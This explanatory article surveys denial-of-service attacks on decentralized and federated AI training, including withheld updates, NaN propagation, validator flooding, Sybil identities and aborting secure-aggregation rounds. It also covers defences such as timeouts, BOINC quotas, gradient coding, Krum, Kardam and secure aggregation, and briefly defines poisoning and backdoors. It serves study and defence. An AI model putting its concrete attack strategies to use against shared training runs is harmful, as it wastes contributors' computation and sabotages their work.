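# Denial-of-service attacks on decentralized AI training

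## How a shared training run works and how it can be stopped

Decentralized training builds one AI model on many computers that separate parties own and connect over the internet. The owners may be universities, small companies or people with a graphics card at home, and they need not know or trust each other. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker tries to halt training or slow it until it makes little progress, rather than steal the model or change its output unnoticed.

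The term "denial of service" comes from attacks on websites, in which a flood of requests crowds out ordinary visitors. Flooding works against a training run too, but an attacker often has a method that needs fewer resources. The computers in a run depend on each other's results, so one machine that sends nothing can hold up hundreds of others. How far the damage spreads depends on how the run divides the work, which engineers have changed several times since the volunteer computing projects of the late 1990s.

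### One training step

A neural network's output depends on many numbers called weights, which training adjusts to reduce the model's errors on its training data. A computer that does part of this work is called a worker. Engineers also call it a peer when there is no central server, and a client in federated learning, where phones or hospitals train a shared model without sharing their data.

In each step a worker runs a batch of data through the model, measures the error and computes a gradient: the direction and size of the weight change that would reduce the error on that batch. The run then combines the gradients of all workers into one, an operation known as aggregation, and shifts the weights accordingly. With n workers, gradients g₁ to gₙ and a step size η, the new weights are

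w_new = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

If a weight is 2.00, the step size is 0.1, and three workers send gradients of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the average gradient is 0.6 and the weight moves to 1.94. If the gradient of 0.9 never arrives, the run can either wait for it or average the other two and move the weight to 1.955. Continuing without it breaks nothing in this example, but the missing worker's data no longer affects the result. In many runs, workers send the accumulated change in their weights after several steps instead of a single gradient. Here, "update" means either one.

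### Where workers wait

Under data parallelism, every worker holds a copy of the whole model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the governance of such runs, describes how each copy learns from its own share of the data and then synchronizes with the others. To synchronize, the workers may send their gradients to a central server or use an all-reduce, a procedure in which they average their gradients among themselves and all receive the result. In both arrangements, an average over n workers needs n gradients, so the fastest worker waits until the slowest has sent its gradient.

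*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on an internet training system by the company Pluralis Research, describes how standard data-centre software handles a machine disappearing in the middle of this exchange. The operation stalls until a time limit expires, the software aborts the whole group of machines, and the operator has to restart the job from the last saved copy of the model. This is tolerable in a building full of spare machines, but a run whose workers leave every few minutes spends most of its time restarting.

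Workers training a model over the internet compute alone for a while and synchronize rarely, because their connections are too slow to synchronize at every step. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, puts typical home upload speed at about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, a model with 671 billion parameters (weights) would take some 5,000 years to train if workers exchanged full gradients after every batch. Workers training INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect, computed for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing.

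An attack that stalls the run for five minutes adds about 11% to a 45-minute cycle, whereas it would make a one-minute step six times as long. But if a worker drops out just before synchronization, the run loses up to 38 minutes of that worker's work.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into consecutive stages held by different workers, so a computer with little memory can help train a large model. A batch travels forward through the stages, each of which passes its output, called an activation, to the next. The last stage computes the error, and gradients travel back along the same route. Several batches can be in the pipeline at once, which keeps the stages busy, but each stage still depends on its neighbours for input. If a stage's only worker stops responding, batches accumulate at the earlier stages and the later stages run out of input.

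Large runs therefore combine the two methods and give each stage several workers. If workers fail independently and each is silent 1% of the time, a seven-stage pipeline with one worker per stage has all its workers responding only 93% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a stage with two workers loses both at once only 0.01% of the time. But failures caused by an attacker need not be independent. Someone who controls both workers in a stage can silence them together, which disables that stage however many healthy workers the other stages have.

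### Three routes to a halt

The Pluralis paper *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) is about detecting corrupted messages between stages by comparing them with running averages. It defines denial of service as intentionally impeding or halting training, and names three ways to do this, each exploiting a different dependency.

An attacker can exploit the waiting just described by dropping essential updates. The attacker joins the run, accepts a share of the work and withholds the result. This takes almost no resources, since the attacker doesn't have to do the computation.

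An attacker can exploit the receiving software by sending data that breaks the protocol, such as a message that has the wrong length, arrives out of order or contains something that is not a valid number. An invalid value can spread to every worker because, in standard computer arithmetic, a sum that includes one "not a number" entry is itself "not a number". The average is then also "not a number", and every worker copies it into its weights. A receiver can catch such a value with little computation if it checks before adding.

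An attacker can flood the system with more submissions than it can check. Suppose a validator, a participant that checks other participants' work, can examine 60 updates per round, which is more than enough for 40 honest workers who send one each. If an attacker adds 160 junk updates, a validator that picks 60 of the 200 at random will reach only 12 of the honest ones on average. The attack can work even if the junk deceives no one, as long as it takes more effort to reject than to produce.

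### Neighbouring attacks

Poisoning means sending harmful data or updates to change what the model learns. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, separates targeted attacks from untargeted ones. Targeted attacks degrade the model on only one task, while untargeted attacks lower its overall performance or keep training from converging (settling on a good set of weights). A backdoor is a hidden fault that appears only under conditions the attacker has chosen. Free-riding means doing little or no work while collecting the reward or the finished model.

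An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the run to finish and people to use the model, and a free-rider needs a finished model or a steady flow of payments. Both lose if the run stops, which is what a denial-of-service attacker wants.

Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that the attacks overlap in their effects. Untargeted poisoning crude enough to prevent convergence uses up the workers' time and leaves no usable model, so it amounts to denial of service. The experiments in *SENTINEL* fall in this overlap. Malicious workers submit constants, random values or outdated results in place of real activations, and the paper classes these as attempts to interrupt training. Free-riding can do similar harm without any intent to stop the run, so a defence has to deal with missing or worthless updates whatever the motive. A free-rider who stays inactive until training is nearly over withholds the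 same updates as a saboteur would, and one who sends trivial updates takes up a validator's time.

### Crashes, lost messages and Byzantine workers

Engineers of distributed systems classify faults by how badly a machine can behave. In a crash fault, a worker stops and sends nothing more. In an omission fault, which is harder to diagnose, the worker keeps running but a message it should have sent or received goes missing, perhaps because a home router dropped it. A Byzantine worker may do anything, including sending false values, giving different answers to different peers, staying silent and colluding with others. Software that tolerates Byzantine workers therefore cannot take every message at face value, as software that tolerates only crashes and omissions can.

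Denial of service is an attack on liveness, the property that the run keeps making progress. Engineers distinguish liveness from safety, the property that nothing wrong happens, such as a corrupted average entering the model. A run that waits for a verified update from every worker before proceeding is perfectly safe, but a single worker that never responds stops it permanently.

When a worker's update does not arrive on time over the internet, the waiting computer cannot tell why from the missing update alone. The worker's machine may have crashed, its owner may be withholding the update, or network congestion may be delaying it. No rule that looks only at what has arrived can distinguish these cases. If network delay had a known upper limit, silence beyond that limit would prove that something had failed, though not that anyone meant harm. The internet has no such limit. Avraham and colleagues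 design for delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds that may change at any time, and for workers that routinely leave without warning.

Accidental failures are common even in well-run data centres. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, which used 16,384 graphics processors, was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. That is about one interruption every three hours for the whole run, but only one per processor in nearly six years.

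### The price of waiting

Suppose a training step needs answers from all 100 workers, and each worker fails to answer 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 answer is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the run needs 2.7 attempts per step on average. With 1,000 workers, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. For 99% of attempts to succeed with 100 workers, each worker could fail only about once in 10,000 times, which would be hard for a home computer to achieve. If the step instead needed answers from any 95 of the 100 workers, more than 99.9% of attempts would succeed at the original 1% failure rate.

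If one of the 100 workers never responds, a run that requires every worker's answer cannot complete a step, no matter how many times it retries. The usual remedy is a timeout, which removes the worker or lets the run continue without it after a fixed time.

The timeout is hard to choose. Suppose a step normally takes one minute and the timeout is five. A worker that never answers delays the run by four minutes, but only once if the run then removes it for good. A worker that always answers just before the deadline breaks no rule, so it can add four minutes to every step and slow the run to a fifth of its normal speed. Cutting the timeout to 90 seconds limits that delay to half a minute per step, but it also drops honest workers with slow connections. Assume the run has 100 honest workers, and that 5% of their answers take longer than 90 seconds and 0.1% take longer than five minutes. The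 short timeout would then drop about five honest workers in the first step, while the long one would drop about one every ten steps. If the run expelled these workers permanently, the short timeout would remove half of them within 14 steps.

Dropping a late worker from only the current round is gentler, but it lets the attacker come back for the next one. Some systems therefore count failures. In *Agora*, a worker that fails two of its last three averaging rounds shuts itself down. The averaging there runs in the background and does not delay the training steps. In a run that waits at every step, a worker could still go silent in one step out of three under such a rule, and the average step in the example would take 2.3 minutes instead of one. How many late workers a run can drop without harming learning depends on the training method. In tests on models with one billion parameters, Avraham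 and colleagues found that learning suffered only when fewer than about 85% of workers took part in the averaging.

Permanent removal blocks only an identity, so the person behind it can rejoin under a new one. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants. If fifty false workers all stop responding in the same step, they delay the example run by one timeout, or four minutes. If the attacker brings them in one after another, the delay is 200 minutes. The attacker can also use false identities to send more junk submissions and to outnumber honest participants, which weakens any defence that relies on an honest majority. Runs that are open to all must therefore require some expense or effort for each new identity, or make each one prove that it does useful work before the run depends on it.

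### How large these runs are

The largest decentralized runs are big for volunteer projects but small compared with those of the leading AI companies. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) describes its own 72-billion-parameter model as the product of the largest such run to date, in both computation and model size. The table compares it with other prominent runs. The computation column uses the common estimate of six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word).

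| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone with suitable hardware |

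Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousand times the figure for Covenant-72B. Grok 4 dates from 2025, so the gap in compute between Covenant-72B and the newest frontier models is probably larger.

The number of participants matters as much for an attack as the amount of computation. The AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449* reports that about 20 separate peers, each with eight high-end processors, trained Covenant-72B. One silent peer would take away about a twentieth of that run's capacity. *Agora* reports that the Pluralis-8B run used 330 contributed machines over 40 days, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Each machine mattered less in that run, but a design that waited for all 330 would have completed fewer than 4% of its attempts if each machine was silent 1% of the time.

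Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that decentralized training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, although the computation used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. Decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates held, but Epoch AI doubts that they will. The largest active network it found was about 300 times smaller than a frontier data centre. Comparisons with Folding@home, a volunteer biology project, and with the Bitcoin network suggested that decentralized training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

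That forecast is based on the supply of computing power. Its author also names unreliable devices and lack of trust as difficulties, but expects neither to prevent training at scale. He cites two systems, SWARM and Tasklets, as evidence that engineers can manage unreliable devices. He offers no comparable evidence on trust. Dolatabadi and colleagues discuss the same two systems and conclude that frameworks of this kind handle accidental failures but generally lack protection against malicious participants.

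## Volunteer computing and central servers, 1999–2018

Volunteer computing projects relied on strangers' machines long before anyone trained large models that way, but their work was easier to divide. SETI@home, which opened to the public in 1999, searched radio telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial technology. Korpela, Anderson and colleagues (2025) describe in *SETI@home* how the project sent data recorded between 1998 and 2020 to more than 100,000 home computers. Each computer analysed its own piece of the recording and needed nothing from the others, so if one disappeared, the project lost one result and the rest of the work continued.

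### How BOINC handles missing and false results

In 2002 a team led by Anderson at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing BOINC, software that lets other science projects use volunteers' computers in the same way. In *BOINC* (2019), Anderson puts the number of active devices at about 700,000 and describes them as anonymous and untrusted. A BOINC server sends each task to one or more of these devices, and each copy of the task is called an "instance". The scientists who submit a task choose five settings for it.

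| Setting | Rule |
|---|---|
| delay_bound | A result is due this long after the server sends the instance. If none arrives, the server assumes the instance is lost and creates a new one. |
| init_ninstances | The server creates this many instances at the start. |
| min_quorum | The server compares results once this many instances have succeeded. It accepts a result if a strict majority agree. |
| max_error_instances | The whole task fails if more instances than this fail. |
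| max_success_instances | The whole task fails if more instances than this succeed without yielding an accepted result. |

Suppose a task starts with two instances, needs a quorum of two and has a deadline of two weeks, which *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013) gives as typical for that astronomy project. One volunteer returns a result the next day and the other never does. After two weeks the server sends a third instance to someone else. If that result disagrees with the first, the server sends another instance, and continues until a majority of results agree or the task reaches one of its limits. A volunteer who never answers can therefore delay this task by more than two weeks, but doesn't affect other tasks. A shorter deadline could reduce the delay, but Anderson warns that it may increase it, because fewer computers can finish in time.

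Comparing results from different computers catches errors only if the wrong answers differ. A later analysis of an early Einstein@Home search put the chance that a result reported as successful was invalid at 0.36%. According to *The Einstein@Home search for periodic gravitational waves in LIGO S4 data* (2008), the errors were typically unique and irreproducible, so two faulty computers would rarely agree. Colluding computers can deliberately return the same wrong answer, so BOINC by default sends a new instance of a task to a different user, according to a 2025 reply in the mailing list thread *about retrying jobs*. Someone with several accounts can get around this, either by confirming their own false result or by reporting enough failures to exceed the task's error limit.

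Running every task twice cuts a project's capacity at least in half. To avoid most of this loss, BOINC counts how many results in a row from each computer have matched another computer's. Once the count passes a threshold, the server duplicates that computer's tasks only some of the time, and less often as the count grows. Anderson states that this "adaptive replication" takes little more computing than running each task once and keeps the error rate low even with malicious volunteers.

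A computer that fails every task instantly can use up thousands of tasks a day, so BOINC limits how many each computer receives, according to an answer in the forum thread *reached daily quota of 2 results*. At the protein-research project Rosetta@home, the maximum was 100 per processor per day, according to a moderator in the thread *Limit of 8 daily results* (2015). A volunteer in an earlier thread there, *Daily quotas* (2005), says the quota falls by one for each reported error or missed deadline and doubles for each success. Einstein@Home's director confirms the doubling in *Daily quata of 8 results*, where another participant says the minimum is one task a day.

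Under these rules, 99 failures bring a quota of 100 down to one, and seven successes restore it. This fast recovery helps a volunteer who has repaired a faulty machine, but it also helps a saboteur who mixes some good results with bad ones. Only reported errors and missed deadlines count against the quota, so a false result submitted as a success does not reduce it. Such a result can be exposed only by comparing it with results from other computers.

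Anderson also describes two ways to protect the server. To prevent denial-of-service attacks, a project can require encrypted tokens that limit the size of uploaded files. The volunteer's software also waits exponentially longer after each failed connection before trying again, so that hundreds of thousands of computers do not overwhelm a server that has just restarted. This waiting rule protects only against accidental floods, because an attacker can run software that ignores it.

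### Parameter servers and backup workers

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so training does not split into independent tasks. If one worker in every step let a two-week deadline pass, 1,000 steps would take 38 years. *Distributed Deep Learning Using Volunteer Computing-Like Paradigm* (2021) nevertheless describes neural network training built on BOINC. In the 2010s, distributed training typically took place in data centres and used a parameter server, a central computer or group of computers that holds the weights. It collects gradients from all workers, updates the weights and sends them out for the next step.

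Even in a data centre, some workers, known as stragglers, are slow because their hardware is failing or other jobs are competing for it. *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (Chen, Monga and colleagues, 2017; first released in 2016) proposed a simple remedy. If a step needs N gradients, the run uses N + b workers. The server updates the weights as soon as any N gradients have arrived and discards the last b. The extra machines are called "backup workers", although none are chosen for that role in advance.

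With N = 100 and b = 5, the run uses 5% more workers, and any five can stay silent without delaying anything. If a sixth goes silent, the server waits as before. Chen and colleagues designed the method for accidental delays, which rarely affect many machines at once. An attacker who controls six workers can stop the run, and one who controls five can keep them all silent, so that a single slow honest worker delays the step. An attacker can also send junk gradients quickly, so that they arrive among the first 100 and the server discards honest gradients that arrive later.

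### Recovering the full gradient when a worker is silent

Backup workers save time by giving up part of the data. *Gradient Coding* (Tandon, Lei and colleagues, 2016) showed how to keep all of it by doing more computation. Each worker processes more than one part of the data and sends a single combination of the resulting gradients. The combinations overlap so that the server can recover the full sum even if some workers don't respond.

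Their example has three workers and splits the data into three parts, whose gradients are g₁, g₂ and g₃. The last column is calculated from the earlier example's gradients of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, which add up to 1.8.

| Worker | Data it processes | What it sends | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parts 1 and 2 | g₁/2 + g₂ | 0.7 |
| B | Parts 2 and 3 | g₂ − g₃ | −0.4 |
| C | Parts 1 and 3 | g₁/2 + g₃ | 1.1 |

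Any two messages are enough to recover the sum:

- If C is silent, the server computes 2A − B = 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.8.
- If B is silent, it computes A + C = 0.7 + 1.1 = 1.8.
- If A is silent, it computes B + 2C = −0.4 + 2.2 = 1.8.

The average is 0.6 in every case, as if all three workers had responded. But each worker has computed two gradients instead of one, which doubles the computation. To recover the exact sum when any s workers fail to respond, s + 1 workers must process each part of the data, and Tandon and colleagues prove that no scheme can use fewer. Compared with a run that has no redundancy, tolerating five unresponsive workers out of 100 would take six times the computation with this method, and 5% more with backup workers.

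A training run can save computation by accepting an approximate sum of the gradients, but the error then depends on which workers fail to respond. Suppose 100 workers form 20 groups of five, and everyone in a group processes the same data. If five workers fail at random, they will almost never make up a whole group. An attacker who can choose which five to silence will pick one group and remove a twentieth of the data from every step. *Gradient Coding Based on Block Designs for Mitigating Adversarial Stragglers* (2019) presents codes that still give only an approximate sum, but distribute the overlaps between workers' data so evenly that the attacker gains nothing by choosing which workers to silence.

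### Junk vectors and robust aggregation

Gradient coding assumes that every result the server receives is correct. If worker A sends 7.0 instead of 0.7 and worker C sends nothing, the server computes a sum of 14.4 and cannot detect the error.

A plain average is just as vulnerable. If two of three workers send 0.4 and 0.5, a third that knows these values can send −0.9, which makes the average zero. The weight then does not change, and an attacker who repeats this at every step halts training while appearing to take part in it. The same worker could instead send −30.9, which makes the average −10 and moves the weight far in the wrong direction. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no rule that adds up the workers' vectors with fixed multipliers, as averaging does, can tolerate even one Byzantine worker.

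Their alternative, Krum, selects one of the submitted vectors instead of averaging them. It assumes that at most f of the n workers are Byzantine. For each vector, the server measures its distance to each of the others, ignores the f + 1 farthest and adds up the squares of the remaining distances. It then updates the model with the vector that has the lowest total.

Suppose five workers send 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 50, and f is 1. Each vector's score then depends on its two nearest neighbours:

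| Vector | Two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.9, 0.6 | about 4,851 |

Krum picks 0.5, which is close to the honest workers' average of 0.6. The plain average of all five values is 10.48. The junk has almost no influence, but the model learns nothing from three of the four honest workers. A variant, Multi-Krum, recovers some of their work by averaging several of the lowest-scoring vectors. Other robust rules use a median, which would be 0.6 here.

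The original Krum requires f to be less than (n − 2)/2, according to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), which changes one step of Multi-Krum to allow any f below n/2. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that, for a similar variant of Krum, the squared distance between the chosen vector and the honest average is at most κ times the honest vectors' mean squared distance from that average, where κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)). With ten workers, κ is 6.75 if one is Byzantine and 18 if four are. The guarantee weakens as the honest workers' vectors differ more, for instance because their data differ. Krum may also never choose the vector of an honest worker with unusual data, such as the one that sent 0.9.

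Krum by itself does little to keep training running during a denial-of-service attack. The server still needs a time limit on waiting for workers' vectors. It must then compare every pair over the full length of the gradient, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 workers and 499,500 for 1,000. An attacker can therefore add workers to increase the server's load, which grows with roughly the square of the number of workers.

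*DRACO* (2018) gives the extra work to the workers instead. Several workers compute the same gradients, and the server can decode the true sum even if up to s adversarial workers send arbitrary messages. The simplest way to guarantee this is to have 2s + 1 workers compute each gradient and take a majority vote, since at least s + 1 copies will be correct. Tolerating one adversarial worker this way triples the computation, and tolerating five multiplies it by eleven. Training then proceeds exactly as it would with only honest workers, and an honest worker's unusual gradient counts in full. As with BOINC's duplicate tasks, copies from honest workers must match, so the server must control which data each worker uses.

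### Updating without waiting, and the problem of fast senders

In asynchronous training, the server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives, without waiting for other workers. If a worker sends nothing, the run loses only that worker's contribution. But an attacker with a fast machine can supply most of the updates, and the worker that sends the most has the most influence.

In *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) proved that if the server sets no limit on how long updates can be delayed or how many a single worker can supply in a row, one Byzantine worker can prevent training from converging just by being faster than all the others. Their system, Kardam, therefore includes a frequency filter, which limits how often the server accepts updates from the same senders.

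The filter keeps a list of the workers behind the last 2f accepted updates, where f is again the assumed maximum number of Byzantine workers. When a new update arrives, the server adds its sender to the list. If any f workers together would then appear more than f times, it rejects the update. With f = 1, this means that no worker may appear twice among three consecutive accepted updates. In the following sequence worker A is much faster than B and C:

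| Arrival | Sender | Last two accepted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | Accepted |
| 2 | A | A | Rejected |
| 3 | B | A | Accepted |
| 4 | A | A, B | Rejected |
| 5 | C | A, B | Accepted |
| 6 | A | B, C | Accepted |
| 7 | A | C, A | Rejected |
| 8 | B | C, A | Accepted |

Worker A sent five of the eight updates, but the server used only two of them.

For any f, the rule in effect requires every 2f + 1 consecutive accepted updates to come from different workers, because a worker that appeared twice would, together with any f − 1 others on the list, exceed the limit. Damaskinos and colleagues tested Kardam with ten workers and f = 3, so after one worker's update was accepted, six other workers had to contribute before it could do so again. If one honest worker in such a run were five times as fast as each of the other nine, it could supply at most one in seven accepted updates,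 so the filter would discard at least 70% of its work.

The filter also brings back some of the waiting that asynchronous training was meant to remove. If three of the ten workers go silent, the remaining seven have to take turns, and the run advances at the speed of the slowest. If a fourth goes silent, too few workers remain to satisfy the filter, and the server eventually rejects everything it receives. Kardam is designed to tolerate only three failures in this case, but ordinary asynchronous training would continue with six workers. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the filter may be too harsh and can reduce the schedule to a shuffled rotation.

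Before this check, every update has to pass another, which compares how much a worker's gradient has changed with how much the model has changed. The server accepts an update only if the ratio of gradient change to model change is among the lowest n − f of the n workers' ratios, or the lowest seven with ten workers and f = 3. Some honest updates fail this test even without an attack, and in experiments without Byzantine workers, Kardam dropped 27.9% or 19.6% of gradients, depending on its settings. Attackers can cause more honest updates to be rejected by sending gradients that barely change. These pass the test without moving the model and push honest workers out of the lowest n − f. The paper proves that in the worst case (n − 2f)/(n − f) of the updates remain useful, or 57% with ten workers and f = 3.

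Kardam also reduces the weight of stale gradients, which workers computed on an older version of the model. The server multiplies each gradient by a factor that equals 1 when the model hasn't been updated since that version and shrinks as the number of updates since then, τ, grows. With e^(−0.2τ), one of the factors tested, a gradient keeps 37% of its weight after five updates and 9% after twelve. In a test where gradients were twelve updates old on average, training diverged without such a factor. A steeper factor, e^(−0.5τ), slowed learning because it almost ignored many updates. Honest workers with slow machines lose most of their influence under this rule, and Kardam's frequency filter penalizes honest workers with fast machines.

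The evidence on how well Kardam resists attack is mixed. When three of ten workers sent their gradients reversed and multiplied by ten, it rejected all the false updates. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020), which proposes a competing method, tested Kardam on image classification with three Byzantine workers and found that it filtered out honest gradients about as often as false ones and failed to converge. *Zeno++* (2019) also criticises Kardam's assumptions, including that fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine.

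All of these limits apply to identities, so in the run with ten workers and f = 3, an attacker who could register seven more workers under different names would have enough to fill every place in the rotation. Kardam assumes a known group of workers, which is reasonable in a data centre but not in a run that anyone can join.

### What work of 2025 and 2026 has kept

Large training runs on the internet, where workers synchronize rarely, have not adopted the parameter server that receives a gradient from every worker at every step. In a run like INTELLECT-1, using gradient coding to tolerate one worker that sends nothing would double the computing time between exchanges from 38 minutes to 76, whereas continuing without that worker would lose only its share of the work.

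The idea behind backup workers has lasted better. *Straggler-Resilient Distributed Machine Learning with Dynamic Backup Workers* (Xiong, Singh and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to training without a server. Each worker waits for only some of its neighbours and adjusts how many it waits for as training proceeds. Pluralis's 2026 system *Agora* also continues when some workers miss an averaging round.

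Researchers are still developing the theory of robust aggregation. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) revisits Multi-Krum, nine years after Krum appeared, to look for an optimal definition of robustness. *Weight for Robustness* (2025) studies fault-tolerant asynchronous training, which Kardam addressed in 2018.

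## Federated learning: missing clients and spoiled sums, from 2017

In each round of federated learning, a central server picks some of the clients, such as phones or hospitals, usually at random, and sends them the current model. Each client trains the model on its private data and sends back an update. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the model and begins the next round with a new selection of clients.

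Phones lose power or network access without warning. A server that averages whatever it receives can carry on without the missing updates, but it sees each client's update, which can expose private data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a keyboard model that learns to predict the next word, where someone who inspects a phone's latest update can sometimes tell which words its owner typed. The paper's protocol, secure aggregation, lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. It also makes the clients depend on each other, so enough missing clients can stop a round.

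### Adding up masked updates

Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 4, 5 and 9, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock does at 12. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. A and B agree on 37, A and C on 58, and B and C on 21.

| Client | Update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
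| A | 4 | + 37 + 58 | 99 |
| B | 5 | − 37 + 21 | 89 |
| C | 9 | − 58 − 21 | 30 |

The masks cancel, so the three messages add up to 218, which wraps around to 18, the correct sum. The server can't learn anything about an update from any single message. A real update may contain millions of numbers, so each pair of clients agrees only on a short seed, from which both generate the same long mask.

If C disappears before sending its message, the server gets 99 + 89 = 188, which wraps around to 88 instead of 9. The extra 79 comes from the two masks that A and B shared with C. The server could ask A and B for them, but B might disappear before answering, and the server would then need B's masks too. In the worst case, recovery would take as many rounds of messages as there are clients.

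To avoid this, each client splits the secret key behind its masks into shares and gives one to every other client before anyone sends an update. The method, Shamir's secret sharing, makes the secret the value of a curve at x = 0. With a threshold of two, the curve is a straight line. If the secret is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x, the shares are the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points fix the line and reveal the 7, but one point reveals nothing about it. Higher thresholds use curves that take more points to fix.

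If C is only slow, its message may arrive after the server has given up on it and reconstructed its masks. The server could then remove the masks and read the update. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask and splits that mask's seed into shares. The other clients reveal shares of C's key if C is missing, or of C's private seed if its message has arrived, but never both.

The full protocol has five steps:

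1. Clients publish the keys from which each pair derives its seed.
2. Each client sends encrypted shares of its two secrets to the others, through the server.
3. Each client sends its masked update.
4. The remaining clients sign the list of those whose updates arrived.
5. They reveal the shares that the server needs to remove the leftover masks.

If fewer clients than the threshold respond at any step, the server aborts the round.

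### How many clients can leave

Bonawitz and colleagues set the threshold for completing a round at just over two-thirds of the clients, or 67 of 100, to protect against a server that colludes with just under a third of them. The server can still sum the updates it has received if 33 clients leave, but if a 34th leaves, the round fails and all the training that the clients did for it is lost.

Lowering the threshold would make the round harder to stop but weaken its privacy. To read one client's update, a dishonest server needs enough shares of both of that client's secrets. It could try telling some clients that the target has left and others that it has not. With a threshold of 67 it needs 134 answers, but an honest client answers only once, so 100 clients can supply them only if 34 are accomplices who answer twice. The same calculation for other thresholds gives:

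| Threshold, of 100 clients | Withdrawals that abort the round | Accomplices a dishonest server needs |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 | 2 |
| 67 | 34 | 34 |
| 90 | 11 | 80 |

Random selection makes it harder for an attacker to place 34 clients in a round. An attacker who controls 20% of a large population gets that many in fewer than one round in a thousand. An attacker who controls 30% does so in about 22% of rounds, and one who controls 40% in about 91%. Ordinary failures help the attacker, because if ten honest phones lose their connections, the attacker needs to withdraw only 24 clients.

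Clients that drop out can slow a round even when too few leave to abort it. Bonawitz and colleagues measured the server's computing time for updates of 100,000 numbers when clients dropped out at the worst moment, after sharing their keys but before sending their updates.

| Clients | None leave | 10% leave | 30% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 seconds | 62 seconds | 143 seconds |
| 1,000 | 4.9 seconds | 181 seconds | 414 seconds |

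When a client goes missing, the server must regenerate the mask that client shared with each remaining client. If 50 of 500 clients leave, the server must regenerate 50 × 450 = 22,500 masks, compared with only 500 private masks if nobody leaves. An attacker who controls a tenth of the clients could therefore make the server's work take about 30 times as long. The prototype ran on a single processor thread, and faster mask generation would shorten these times. But the work also grows with the length of the update, so with the same 50 clients missing, the prototype would take about 17 hours per round on a model with 100 million weights.

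Later protocols reduced some of this overhead. In the original, each client's work grows in proportion to the number of clients. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* presents a design in which it grows far more slowly. However, So, He and colleagues (2022) say in *LightSecAgg* that recovering from withdrawals makes such protocols substantially more complex to design.

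In the 2017 protocol, a client aborts if a message from another client fails to decrypt properly. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that even one attacker-controlled client could make the whole round fail by sending malformed messages to enough others. They leave identifying the culprit to future work and note that doing so often adds several rounds of messages.

### One bad input in a hidden sum

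A client can also follow every step of the protocol and still enter a junk update. If C in the example enters 70 instead of 9, the server receives 91 from C instead of 30, and the sum becomes 79 instead of 18. The server cannot tell that 91 is wrong, because the masks make every number from 0 to 99 equally likely. The sum of 79 may look suspicious, but it does not identify C. Krum and similar robust aggregation rules cannot help, because they compare individual updates, which the masks hide.

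Bonawitz and colleagues suggest discarding an obviously malformed sum and repeating the round with different clients. That works if junk is rare. If 1% of a large population of clients always sends junk, a server that selects 100 clients at random needs an average of 2.7 attempts to get a usable sum, the same as in the earlier example of 100 workers who each fail to answer 1% of the time. A client that only doubles its real values would be harder to notice.

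*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes detecting malformed updates from removing them, because a server that can only detect them has to abort the round whenever it finds one, so a single client can keep it from ever training the model. If the server can also remove malformed updates, it continues the round with the rest.

### Proofs that an update is well formed

A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update passes a test without revealing the update. In 2017 Bonawitz and colleagues judged that even one such proof, using the best techniques they knew, would take more resources than their entire protocol. EIFFeL reduced the resources needed by having the clients check each other.

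The server first publishes a test, such as a limit on the size of an update. Each client creates a proof that its update passes, splits both the update and the proof into shares, and gives every other client one share of each. The other clients check the proof together without seeing the update. They then add up their shares of only the updates that passed, and the server reconstructs the sum.

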